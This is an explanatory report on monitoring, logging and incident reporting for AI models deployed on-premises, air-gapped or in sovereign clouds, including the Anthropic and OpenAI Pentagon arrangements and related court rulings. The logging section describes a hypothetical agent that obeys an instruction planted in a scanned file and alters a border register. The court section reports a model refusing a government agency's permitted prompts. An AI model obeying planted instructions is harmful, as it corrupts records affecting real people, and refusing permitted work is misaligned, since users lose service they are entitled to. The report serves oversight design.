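# Monitoring and incident reporting for AI models in sovereign and on-premises infrastructure

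## Types of deployment and who can see what

Monitoring an AI model after its release means keeping records of what it does in use, to notice failures and misuse, trace their causes and correct them. Incident reporting means telling a public authority, or the company that trained the model, when something has gone wrong. Both are simplest when that company runs the model on its own servers. But governments and companies increasingly run large models on-premises (on machines in their own facilities) or in a sovereign cloud (cloud infrastructure that one state keeps under its legal control through rules on location, staff or ownership). The company that trained the model often cannot reach those machines and may learn little or nothing about what happens on them.

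Suppose that an interior ministry wants to use a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models on the market, to summarise case files and translate seized documents. The files are not allowed to leave the building, so the ministry buys servers, installs the model on them and connects it only to the internal network. If the ministry had used the model over the internet, every prompt and answer would have passed through computers that the developer controls. The developer could have filtered and counted the traffic, kept logs (stored records of single events, such as a prompt or a change of settings) and closed the account of a user who kept asking for malware. When the model runs on the ministry's own servers, the developer cannot see the prompts and answers, the number of users, the databases and tools that the ministry has attached, or attempts to persuade the model to ignore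 its safeguards. The developer also may not know which version is running.

The ministry is invented, but such customers exist. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* reports Google's statement that early customer feedback inspired it to bring its Gemini models into customers' data centres. The article lists three Singaporean government bodies among those customers, including the Home Team Science and Technology Agency.

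Four roles matter throughout this report. The developer is the organisation that trained the model; EU law calls it the provider. The operator runs the machines that host the model, and the deployer uses the model for its own purposes. The regulator is the public authority that enforces rules on the model or its use. One organisation can hold several roles. The ministry above is both operator and deployer, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, where OpenAI is developer, operator and maker of the application. The roles can also be split between organisations. For example, Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model by the French developer Mistral, on its Azure cloud.

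The vendor that sells an on-premises system may not be the model's developer. Google sells its own Gemini models for use on customers' premises, while Microsoft's equivalent serves models from Microsoft's catalogue or the customer's own registry, according to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?*. When the vendor and developer are separate companies, what the vendor can see at a site helps the developer only if the vendor shares it.

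### What monitoring achieves on a developer's own service

In an on-premises deployment, the developer loses access that it uses elsewhere to detect incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of detection. Filters and fast classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise harmful text, check prompts and outputs while the user waits. Flagged exchanges go to slower classifiers, which can use more computation because nobody is waiting for the result. Other monitors periodically search the accumulated logs for failures that the fast classifiers miss. Somebody then has to separate real incidents from false alarms and rank the real ones by severity.

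Monitoring also preserves records that an investigator will need later: inputs and outputs, the model's version and configuration, the actions an AI agent took with its tools, and any changes to permissions or safeguards. Without them, an investigator may know that the model did harm but be unable to find out why.

Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Seven explicitly include monitoring of users: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Six explicitly include monitoring of outputs, while the other five refer to it only vaguely. The details differ considerably. OpenAI lists usage monitoring as a way to stop or catch hostile users, xAI applies classifiers to questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, and Anthropic mentions keeping logs for analysis of past traffic. Because the comparison covers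 only public documents, it indicates which practices companies have written down. A practice's absence from a framework is only weak evidence that the company doesn't use it.

Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer having access to the traffic. Bug bounties, which eight of the eleven companies offer, are a partial exception. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in the public version of a model has probably found it in a ministry's on-premises copy too, although the fix still has to be installed there. Another partial exception is what the comparison calls downstream attribution, which only Microsoft and NVIDIA mention. NVIDIA watermarks its models' output so that others can later recognise it. This could work even for output that leaves a closed site, provided that the operator keeps watermarking on and someone outside checks for it.

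Some safeguards can be supplied with the model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises release of Gemini includes tools that detect harmful content and enforce policy, as well as audit logs, which record who did what on the system. But a filter on a closed site is only as current as its last update, and its alerts go to the customer. Unless the customer shares them, nobody can match an odd pattern in one ministry with the same pattern in another.

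Monitoring with full access still misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The figure is a poor guide to misuse because production incidents include ordinary service faults, but it suggests that a closed site needs a way for staff to report problems as well as monitoring software.

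### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues divide the information a government might want about a released model into three kinds, which is useful because different parties hold each kind.

Integration and usage information covers how a model reaches the market and who builds on it, including the number of users, the volume of requests and the share of each industry or region. The operator usually has this information. Application usage information covers what people do with a particular product, such as therapy or screening CVs, and how much the model uses tools such as a web browser. The application's maker usually has this information. Impact and incident information covers effects on people and society, including near misses. It comes from incident reports, surveys of those affected and economic statistics, so a good part of it originates outside the computer system.

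The paper's main argument is that the three sources of information have to be connected. In the ministry, the operator's counters might show that one directorate tripled its use in March. The application's logs would show that the directorate had begun ranking asylum claims with the model. Only appeals and complaints would show that the rankings were wrong. A developer with none of these sources might read about the problem in a newspaper but be unable to tell whether the fault lay in its model, the ministry's instructions or how officials used the rankings.

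Testing a model thoroughly before handover does not remove the need to monitor it afterwards. Stein and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot fully predict downstream effects, partly because a model combined with new tools can do things that it could not do alone. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Testing before delivery is still worth doing, and at a closed site it may be the developer's last good chance to examine the model, but it does not cover the part of the risk that the customer's own set-up creates.

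Stein and colleagues mention several reasons not to collect the data: users' privacy, the cost, the commercial value of usage figures, and the danger that other attackers will learn from reports of misuse. A ministry has a further reason, because even the number of requests per day can reveal that an operation is under way.

### Five arrangements

A developer-run service with regional storage changes monitoring the least. The developer runs the model and commits to keeping the customer's data in a particular country or region. If a service such as ChatGPT stores a customer's records in that customer's country, the prompts still pass through software that the developer runs, so every layer of monitoring described above can still work. The contract and data residency laws, which require data to be stored or processed within a territory, limit this monitoring. Stein and colleagues note that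 customers often expect privacy from the host, but that the host might still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring.

In a sovereign cloud with a local operator, a domestic company runs the machines and a foreign one supplies much of the technology. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) presents Proximus Luxembourg as a local partner that combines Microsoft's software with its own sovereign-cloud business. The local operator holds the counters and logs, and the developer learns what the operator agrees to tell it. The same is true of some deployments that make no claim to sovereignty. For example, the cloud company Cirrascale offers Gemini to companies and public bodies from its own data centres, according to a press release in StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google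 Distributed Cloud* (2026). Proximus also advertises a fully disconnected mode, so a local operator can run the system on an isolated network.

The third arrangement is an on-premises system that stays connected to its vendor. Google's version is Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API, released as a public preview in September 2025 (Google, 2025). The customer orders and installs Google-certified hardware, then orders the model. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says the customer can keep all its data on its premises. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed to protect the model's weights and the prompts in use. Google also provides remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software loaded on it.

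The data that leaves the building is telemetry, meaning measurements of a running system. Google's documentation lists successful requests, unique users, input and output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), response times, failures, and the load, temperature and power draw of the graphics processors. Most of the request and token figures include the name of the model. Logging is always on, but the documentation does not say whether the log entries contain prompts or who at Google may read them. The figures go to a Google Cloud project that the customer has to configure, so it is quite possible that the customer studies them daily and nobody at Google does. Google could use the figures to spot a sudden rise in volume, but not to distinguish a thousand tokens of working attack code from a thousand tokens of translated correspondence.

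An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, and data enters or leaves only by a controlled manual or one-way transfer. Google sells one in which the customer downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive and compares a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that the file is unchanged. Google's datasheet describes the product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Microsoft's counterpart, Azure Local with disconnected operations, works similarly. According to Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*, the customer needs Microsoft's approval, then downloads more than 250 gigabytes of files and a small manifest that holds the licence. Microsoft receives no metadata from the installation and charges by the number of processor cores the customer manages, so it knows roughly how big the site is but not how busy it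 is.

Air-gapped customers must bring in every update themselves and take out any logs they want Microsoft's support staff to examine. They also download and import the model-serving software as an expansion pack. Microsoft's support for fully disconnected operation is new. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, reported in December 2025 that Azure Local still had to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days, if only for billing. Disconnected operation ends that contact, which gave Microsoft little information beyond regular confirmation that the system existed. Phillips announced in February 2026 that large models were available to "qualified customers" at disconnected sites, but Microsoft's documentation still labels the model-serving product a preview, with access on request.

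The last type of deployment is the self-hosted open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run without the developer's involvement. The documentation of Aspire, a toolkit for programmers, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a Mistral 7B model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence among the models packaged for local use. Microsoft also explains how to convert other models for its Foundry Local software. The version for personal devices works offline and needs no Azure subscription. There may be no customer relationship at all. Stein and colleagues point out that when a company runs an open-weight model on rented cloud servers, the host still receives usage data. On privately owned hardware, the hosts are small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect such data at scale.

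The table compares the arrangements. Its entries for connected and air-gapped systems come mainly from Google's and Microsoft's documentation. The other entries follow from who runs the machines, and in those cases a contract can expand or limit what each party can see.

| Arrangement | Content of prompts and outputs | Usage counts | Model version | Updates | Shutdown by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
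| Developer-run service, regional storage | Visible, within the limits of contract and law | Visible | Known | Developer installs them | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| Sovereign cloud, local operator | Only what the operator shares | Only what the operator reports | Known if the operator reports it | Developer supplies, operator installs | Only with the operator's help |
| On-premises, connected to the vendor | Stays on site; content of Google's logs unclear | Requests, users and tokens go to the vendor's cloud | Model name accompanies most counts | Possible over the connection | Possible in principle over the connection |
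| Air-gapped | None, unless the customer exports logs | None; the vendor knows the licensed size | Version delivered, not version running | Customer carries them in | No remote means; vendor can refuse new versions |
| Self-hosted open-weight | None | None on private hardware | Versions published, not version running | User may ignore them | None |

When the vendor and the developer are different companies, the entries for connected and air-gapped systems describe what the vendor can see, and the developer may see even less.

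### What the local regulator can see

When a model moves into a country, the country's regulator sometimes gains the access to information that the developer loses. Google's air-gapped racks, for example, collect operational and audit logs, and the customer decides how long to keep them. If the customer is a ministry, an inspector with a legal right to enter it could read those logs on site, but Google could not read them. The inspector would then know more than Google, unless the ministry kept the logs for only a few days.

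When the developer runs the service, it can examine every prompt, while the regulator sees only what it has asked for and received, even though the records may be stored near its office. Stein and colleagues found that governments knew little about how different sectors use AI, even where ordinary commercial hosts held the figures. If an official runs an open-weight model on a private laptop, neither the developer nor the regulator sees anything. In military deployments, secrecy may shut out both the developer and the civilian regulator.

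What a regulator or developer can see depends on which records the software sends out and who has the right, by contract or by statute, to read the records that stay behind. The location of the servers alone does not determine this. Microsoft sells the same Azure Local appliance with limited connectivity or with an air gap, and the servers can be in the same room either way. Even with the connection, according to Microsoft's documentation, the traffic of the machines that run the workloads stays on the customer's own network.

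## How developers keep or lose access inside a closed network

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has agreed to very different terms with two developers for using their models on classified networks. Anthropic handed over its Claude models and could not change them afterwards or see how the Department used them. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would supply its models only as a cloud service and keep running the safeguards itself. Because the customer and the need for secrecy were the same in both cases, secrecy alone does not determine what a developer can see.

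The details of Anthropic's arrangement became public because the company sued the government. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Many of the technical facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He has an interest in the case, but the government had strong reason to contradict him and did not, and it relied on his description of its own testing. There is less evidence about OpenAI's arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is a company announcement that quotes part of the contract and describes the rest.

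### Anthropic's arrangement

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it supplies the model to the Department or to a prime contractor. The cloud companies and the Department then run security tests and evaluate the model's behaviour by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to the Department's feedback.

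The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to follow a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the detection software only records a risk score for prompts. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

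Anthropic's usage policy for the Department was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin described it as a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Department did. Anthropic would therefore have learned of a breach only if someone reported it.

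One episode suggests how news of a model's use in a closed network might reach its developer. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with one of the Department's software vendors. Anything the executive knew about that use almost certainly did not come from Anthropic's own monitoring. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later confirmed to the Department that the company had no objection to it.

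Updates also depend on the customer. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests, and the Department controls when the replacement enters service. If Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw, the model keeps running until the Department removes it.

Anthropic repeated this point to a second court in April 2026, saying it could not manipulate Claude once the model was inside classified military networks (Associated Press, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic*, reporting on the same filing, adds that the company denied having any visibility or "kill switch".

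### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the government announced its ban on Anthropic. The deployment is cloud-only. OpenAI does not put models on edge devices (hardware in the field), where it thinks they could be used in autonomous lethal weapons. It runs what it calls a safety stack around the model, which includes classifiers that it operates and updates, and it claims full discretion over this stack.

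OpenAI has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. It says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that the Department does not cross them. Cleared OpenAI engineers will work alongside the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department breaks the terms, as it could with any other contract.

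The contract clauses that OpenAI quotes deal almost entirely with what the Department may do with the model. They permit all lawful purposes, subject to limits on weapons, surveillance and domestic law enforcement. The cloud-only restriction, the classifiers and the cleared staff appear only in OpenAI's description, so an outsider cannot tell whether the contract requires the Department to admit OpenAI's reviewers or whether the Department has just agreed to admit them for now.

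The announcement also does not name the cloud's operator. It does not say whether OpenAI's staff may read prompts or only see the classifiers' alerts, whether alerts may leave the classified network, how long anyone keeps the logs, or whether the Department tests a new classifier before OpenAI switches it on. It mentions no duty for OpenAI and the Department to report incidents to each other or to any third party. It does not define the role of a researcher "in the loop", which could range from reviewing flagged prompts every day to speaking with the engineers twice a year.

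It is also unclear what would count as a breach. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the restrictions. The quoted text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (January 2023). But it bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, and that phrase is undated.

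OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's terms were stricter, because the company kept two outright prohibitions and refused to accept "all lawful uses", but it had no way to check compliance. If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI accepted broader permissions and obtained some ability to see whether the Department stays within them. The table compares Judge Lin's findings with OpenAI's account.

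| Step | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Anthropic supplies the model; the Department or a contractor deploys it | OpenAI deploys through a cloud whose operator it does not name |
| Running the safeguards | A monitor scores prompts but cannot intervene | OpenAI runs the classifiers |
| Seeing use | Anthropic sees neither prompts nor risk scores | OpenAI says it can verify its red lines; access to prompts unspecified |
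| Approving updates | The Department, after tests of each new model | OpenAI updates classifiers; any approval by the Department unspecified |
| Response to a breach | Contractual remedies; no remote shutdown | Termination of the contract; technical cut-off not described |

### Two designations, two rulings

The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the Department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

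Press accounts disagree about when the ban began. Deutscher (2026), in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban*, puts it in June. The court records give an earlier sequence:

- On 27 February, at 3:47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.
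- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination, and Anthropic received the letter the next day.
- On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), issued on 8 April, dates the disputed decision to 3 March. The June date probably comes from the Department's decision to reaffirm the designation, which Miller (2026) reported on 5 June in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

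The dispute went to two courts because the Department had used two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from national-security systems, and Anthropic challenged its designation under that section before Judge Lin in California. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of a 2018 supply-chain law, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) contests the notice under that section in the D.C. Circuit.

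In the California case, the government first argued that Anthropic had dangerous access, but later dropped the argument. Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a declaration on 17 March, he called this reasonably likely. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. In its final briefs, the government wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern" and that it now feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" new version.

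Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found no articulable basis for the fear of sabotage. The Department tested each model and chose when to deploy it, and many other suppliers of defence software could also try to hide something in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts by an adversary, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

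The finding on access is the most useful part of the ruling for monitoring, but it does not show that the government's tests would catch a planted fault. The government only offered no evidence that they would miss one. These tests sample a model's behaviour, so they could miss a fault that appears only after a rare prompt.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. In the passages that Deutscher quotes, the court says that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks", and that the restrictions had stopped work for government users "on more than one occasion". Those passages do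 not mention remote access.

Restrictions of this kind are built into the model before delivery, so they would work the same way on a server with no outside connection, and Anthropic would not know when they took effect. The D.C. ruling is therefore compatible with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic had no access. The judges' questions in May also raised concerns that do not depend on a remote connection. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas on the model's unpredictability and Judge Neomi Rao's remark that it was "a fundamental black box". In the few sentences quoted, the majority relies on what Anthropic built into the model, though access may have played some smaller role in its reasoning.

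The California record includes one example of such a refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Judge Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was dissatisfied with the solution. If the D.C. Circuit was referring to this episode, the two courts interpreted it very differently.

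Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented in the D.C. case. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing on 16 November 2026, with no order suspending the section 4713 designation. In California, the government had appealed against Judge Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Judge Lin's August decision thus removed one designation while the other remained in force. When the courts had split in the same way in April, Axios reported that Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could continue to work with other agencies.

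### Whether a vendor can watch without interfering

Governments have a serious reason to keep vendors out. A company that can watch a system may also be able to interfere with it, and another government may be able to order it to do so. Thayer (2026) made the military version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He wrote that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". An article on Lawfare, a national-security law website, questioned the government's measures but still granted that Claude posed some worrying problems of vendor reliability.

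Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had proposed that the Department call it in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. A commander who has to wait for a supplier to answer the phone has a legitimate complaint, whether or not the supplier can see the system. However, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

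The Department's own choices count against the broadest form of the objection, because it evidently did not regard a vendor's presence as intolerable in itself. On the day it moved to exclude Anthropic, which had no access to its systems, it agreed, by OpenAI's account, to let OpenAI run the safeguards. Its dispute with Anthropic was over the conditions the company set and, if Judge Lin is right, the company's public criticism.

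A foreign government is in a weaker position than the Pentagon because, unlike Washington, it has no authority over an American vendor. In June 2026, a US export directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A vendor's promise of continuous service gives a foreign customer little protection if the vendor's own government orders it to stop. Government orders can also force a vendor to supply a model. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions.

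An order to cut service could immediately end a cloud customer's access to a model. A ministry with an installed copy would still have a working model, but would not receive a replacement if someone found a flaw. Keeping the model disconnected protects the ministry from a sudden loss of service but prevents the developer from monitoring the model.

Defenders of vendor monitoring can reply that a monitor can record events without being able to block them, and that a one-way link can carry its findings out without carrying commands in. The monitor on Claude Gov already has the first part of this design, since it scores prompts but cannot affect the model. If the Department sent Anthropic a summary of the scores, the company would learn something about misuse without gaining a way to interrupt an operation. There is no evidence that the two sides tried this.

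The separation is weakest where the monitor needs updates, because whoever supplies them could introduce something harmful. The customer can test each update before installing it, but the monitor will then always be somewhat out of date. Using a classifier to block dangerous requests is a form of control, but only recording them does not prevent the harm. OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers block requests or only record them.

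Information gives a vendor influence even without technical control. A company that learns of a use it dislikes can complain, go to the press, or decline to renew the contract. One reason Michael's memorandum gave for treating Anthropic as a risk was that its leadership had "questioned the use of their technology." If a vendor can lose its contract just for asking questions, a one-way link will not reassure the customer, and the vendor may prefer not to ask how its technology is used.

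Finally, a developer can influence a model it cannot observe. A model trained to refuse certain tasks will keep refusing them on an isolated network. Judging by the passages quoted from its opinion, the D.C. Circuit treated this as a sufficient risk. A government that removes every remote connection to protect its sovereignty still runs a model whose behaviour the developer shaped, and the developer can no longer learn when that behaviour goes wrong.

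### The contract terms that decide access

Since the same customer accepted both arrangements, a developer's access depends largely on the contract terms. An audit right is the most direct way to let a developer see into a closed system. To be useful, the terms must specify what the auditor may open, because risk scores, configuration records and full prompts reveal very different amounts of information. They must also specify whether an alarm entitles the developer to an inspection or whether the customer must consent each time. OpenAI's published clauses contain no audit right.

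Reviewers with security clearances can be allowed to see material that must not leave the building, but a clearance alone does not give them access. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and still could not see any prompts. The contract has to assign reviewers a task, give them access to the records for it, and specify what they may tell colleagues who have no clearance. If a reviewer finds a new way around the safeguards but may not describe it even in general terms, the developer cannot fix the problem in the next model.

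Update duties should bind both sides. The developer can promise to report known flaws and supply a replacement within a fixed time, and the customer to test and install it by a deadline or record why it has not. Anthropic's arrangement gave the Department control over timing, which is a reasonable defence against a tampered update, but without a deadline a model with a known flaw could stay in service indefinitely.

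A duty to report incidents matters most where the developer cannot observe the model in use. Only the Department and its contractors could have noticed a pattern in Claude Gov's risk scores. If the contract does not require them to report such a finding, Anthropic cannot tell whether a year without reports was a year without incidents. Where the law exempts defence systems from reporting, the duty may exist only in the contract. The contract should also require the developer to tell the customer about flaws found in the public version.

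When OpenAI ends a cloud service, the customer can no longer use it, but when a developer ends a contract for an installed model, the files remain on the customer's machines and the developer depends on the customer to delete them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move off Claude, while Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk and demanded up to six more months of service. A contract can set in advance how long such a transition lasts and who confirms the deletion. For a foreign customer, it should also cover an order from the vendor's government, for example by allowing the customer to keep running the installed version without updates for a limited period.

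## What the logs record, who keeps them and who may read them

An auditor or inspector who gets into a closed site can examine only what the system recorded and the site kept. Engineers decide much of that when they install the model, long before anyone suspects a problem.

Suppose a caseworker in an interior ministry asks an AI agent, a model that can operate other programs, to summarise an asylum file and look up the applicant's date of entry in the border register. A scanned document in the file contains an instruction for the agent to "correct" the register. The agent has permission to write to the register and changes the date. Weeks later, the applicant's lawyer notices the wrong date and complains.

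### The records of one request

The request passes through a login service, an application, a filter, the model server and the register. Each can leave a record.

| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User identity | Account, role, session, time | Who made the request, and were they entitled to? | A shared account hides the individual |
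| Prompt | The caseworker's words, the application's standing instructions, the text of attached documents | Did the instruction come from the caseworker or the file? | Nobody can tell deliberate misuse from a planted instruction |
| Classifier score | Score, alarm threshold, classifier version, action taken | Did the filter notice the planted line? | A filter that missed the line looks the same as one with too lenient a threshold |
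| Model version | Name, checksum of the weights, settings | Which model did this, and who else runs it? | The developer cannot reliably reproduce the failure |
| Tool call | Program, arguments, permissions, result | What did the agent change, and when? | The ministry cannot find other altered entries |
| Output | The text shown to the caseworker | Did the summary mention the change? | Nobody knows whether the caseworker could have noticed |
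| Configuration change | Old and new setting, who approved it | When did the agent gain permission to write? | The investigation cannot reach the decision that made the error possible |

Different programs write these records, so the records need a shared request number and the programs need synchronised clocks. The prompt record also has to include the documents as the model received them. If the application stores only what the caseworker typed, the log will show a harmless question followed by an unexplained change to the register.

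Some records are not kept at the site. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, says that a log of the model's inputs and outputs helps to find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, while tracing a fault to the training data requires records of training runs and dataset versions. The developer holds those training records. If the agent obeyed the planted line because of something in its training, neither the ministry nor the developer could establish that on its own.

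*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that even a complete technical log can be insufficient, because many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective human oversight. If the ministry's agent asked for permission before changing the register, the log might contain only the word "approved", without showing whether the caseworker had read the request or had approved forty that morning without reading them. The paper proposes a minimum record of how people and the system interact. The argument is convincing for decisions on matters such as asylum claims, but such records also track employees' work closely, and staff may reasonably object.

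The prompt record in this example contains a copy of an asylum file, so the log is as sensitive as the most secret document anyone has given the model. A sensible arrangement lets security staff read times, versions, scores and tool names every day, but requires a named person's approval before they open prompts and outputs. The system should also log each time someone reads a record, and the people who administer the model should not be able to delete records of their own changes.

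### Making alterations visible

An administrator who made a mistake, or a ministry facing a lawsuit, has a motive to edit the log. Tamper-evident logging makes later edits detectable by linking each record to all the earlier ones:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 32-byte value. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

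Suppose the change to the border register is record 40,000 and an administrator edits that record a week later. The value h_40000 no longer matches the record. Since h_40000 is an input to h_40001, correcting it makes the next value wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting a record or swapping two has the same effect.

But an administrator who controls the whole log can alter a record, recompute every later value and produce a new chain without errors. The ministry must therefore lodge the last value of each day, the daily digest, with someone the administrator cannot influence, such as a regulator, a court or the developer. The digest is 64 characters long and does not reveal what the records contain, so an official could carry it out of an air-gapped building on a slip of paper. If an inspector later recomputes the chain and gets a different digest, someone has altered the log since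 the ministry lodged the original, although the mismatch alone does not show which record changed.

The method cannot detect an edit made before the day's digest leaves the building, though sending digests hourly shortens that period. It also cannot detect events that the system never recorded. The chain remains valid if the administrator switches logging off for an hour or sends requests straight to the model server, bypassing the logger. A valid chain can also contain entries that were false when recorded, such as one with the wrong user's name.

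Finding events that are missing from a log requires a second source. If the application logged 1,000,000 requests in a day and the model server counted 1,000,400, someone has to explain the difference. Similarly, the register's audit log would show a change with no matching tool call in the agent's log. These comparisons work only if no single person can falsify both sources.

Deletion needs planning because the site will eventually have to erase old or personal data. If the chain includes the prompt itself, erasing the prompt makes the record impossible to verify. Engineers can avoid this by storing the prompt separately and putting only a hash in the chain, computed from the prompt combined with a random value. The random value prevents anyone from identifying a short prompt by guessing. The ministry can then erase the prompt and the random value and still prove that a request took place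 at that time.

### How much storage this takes

Suppose a large site handles 1 million requests a day and logs 12 kilobytes for each, enough for roughly 2,000 words of text. That makes 12 gigabytes a day, or about 2.2 terabytes over six months (183 days), which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Agents produce much more, because the log includes every document they open and every tool result. At 500 kilobytes per request, the same site would produce 500 gigabytes a day and about 92 terabytes in six months, enough to fill several large disks before any backup copies.

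The hashes add less than 6 gigabytes over the whole period, at 32 bytes per record. For an organisation that can afford servers for a frontier model, storage is therefore a weak excuse for keeping no logs. Secrecy, privacy and the labour of controlling access are more plausible reasons.

### Zero retention and vendors' terms

Many customers want the developer to keep no record of their prompts and outputs. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer processes them but does not store them after returning the answer. Filters can still check each request while the user waits. But the developer cannot search old traffic for a kind of misuse it discovers later, or see that one account has spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions.

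A common compromise is to keep content briefly for abuse monitoring. In 2025 the standard terms of OpenAI's and Microsoft's business services let the companies store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this purpose, though approved customers could opt out. These terms can vary by model and region and may have changed since. At the example site, 30 days of records would take up 360 gigabytes for ordinary requests or 15 terabytes for agent traces. The lawyer's complaint about the register might well arrive after those records had been deleted.

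In sovereign and on-premises products, the customer usually decides how long to keep logs, as with Google's air-gapped system.

Zero retention binds only the developer, so the ministry can require the developer to store nothing and still keep a full log of its own. For sensitive work, this is probably the best combination. The worst outcome is a hosted service where the developer deletes everything and the customer assumes the developer is keeping records. Flux Point Studios, a vendor, says in its guide to the EU rules that an AI system often outlives the contract with the company hosting it, so a customer who relies on that company's logs may lose them when the contract ends.

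### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Tools that help officials assess asylum claims count as high-risk, but a tool that only translates documents generally does not. If a ministry starts using a general-purpose assistant to rank asylum claims, it changes the system's purpose and can become the provider of a high-risk system.

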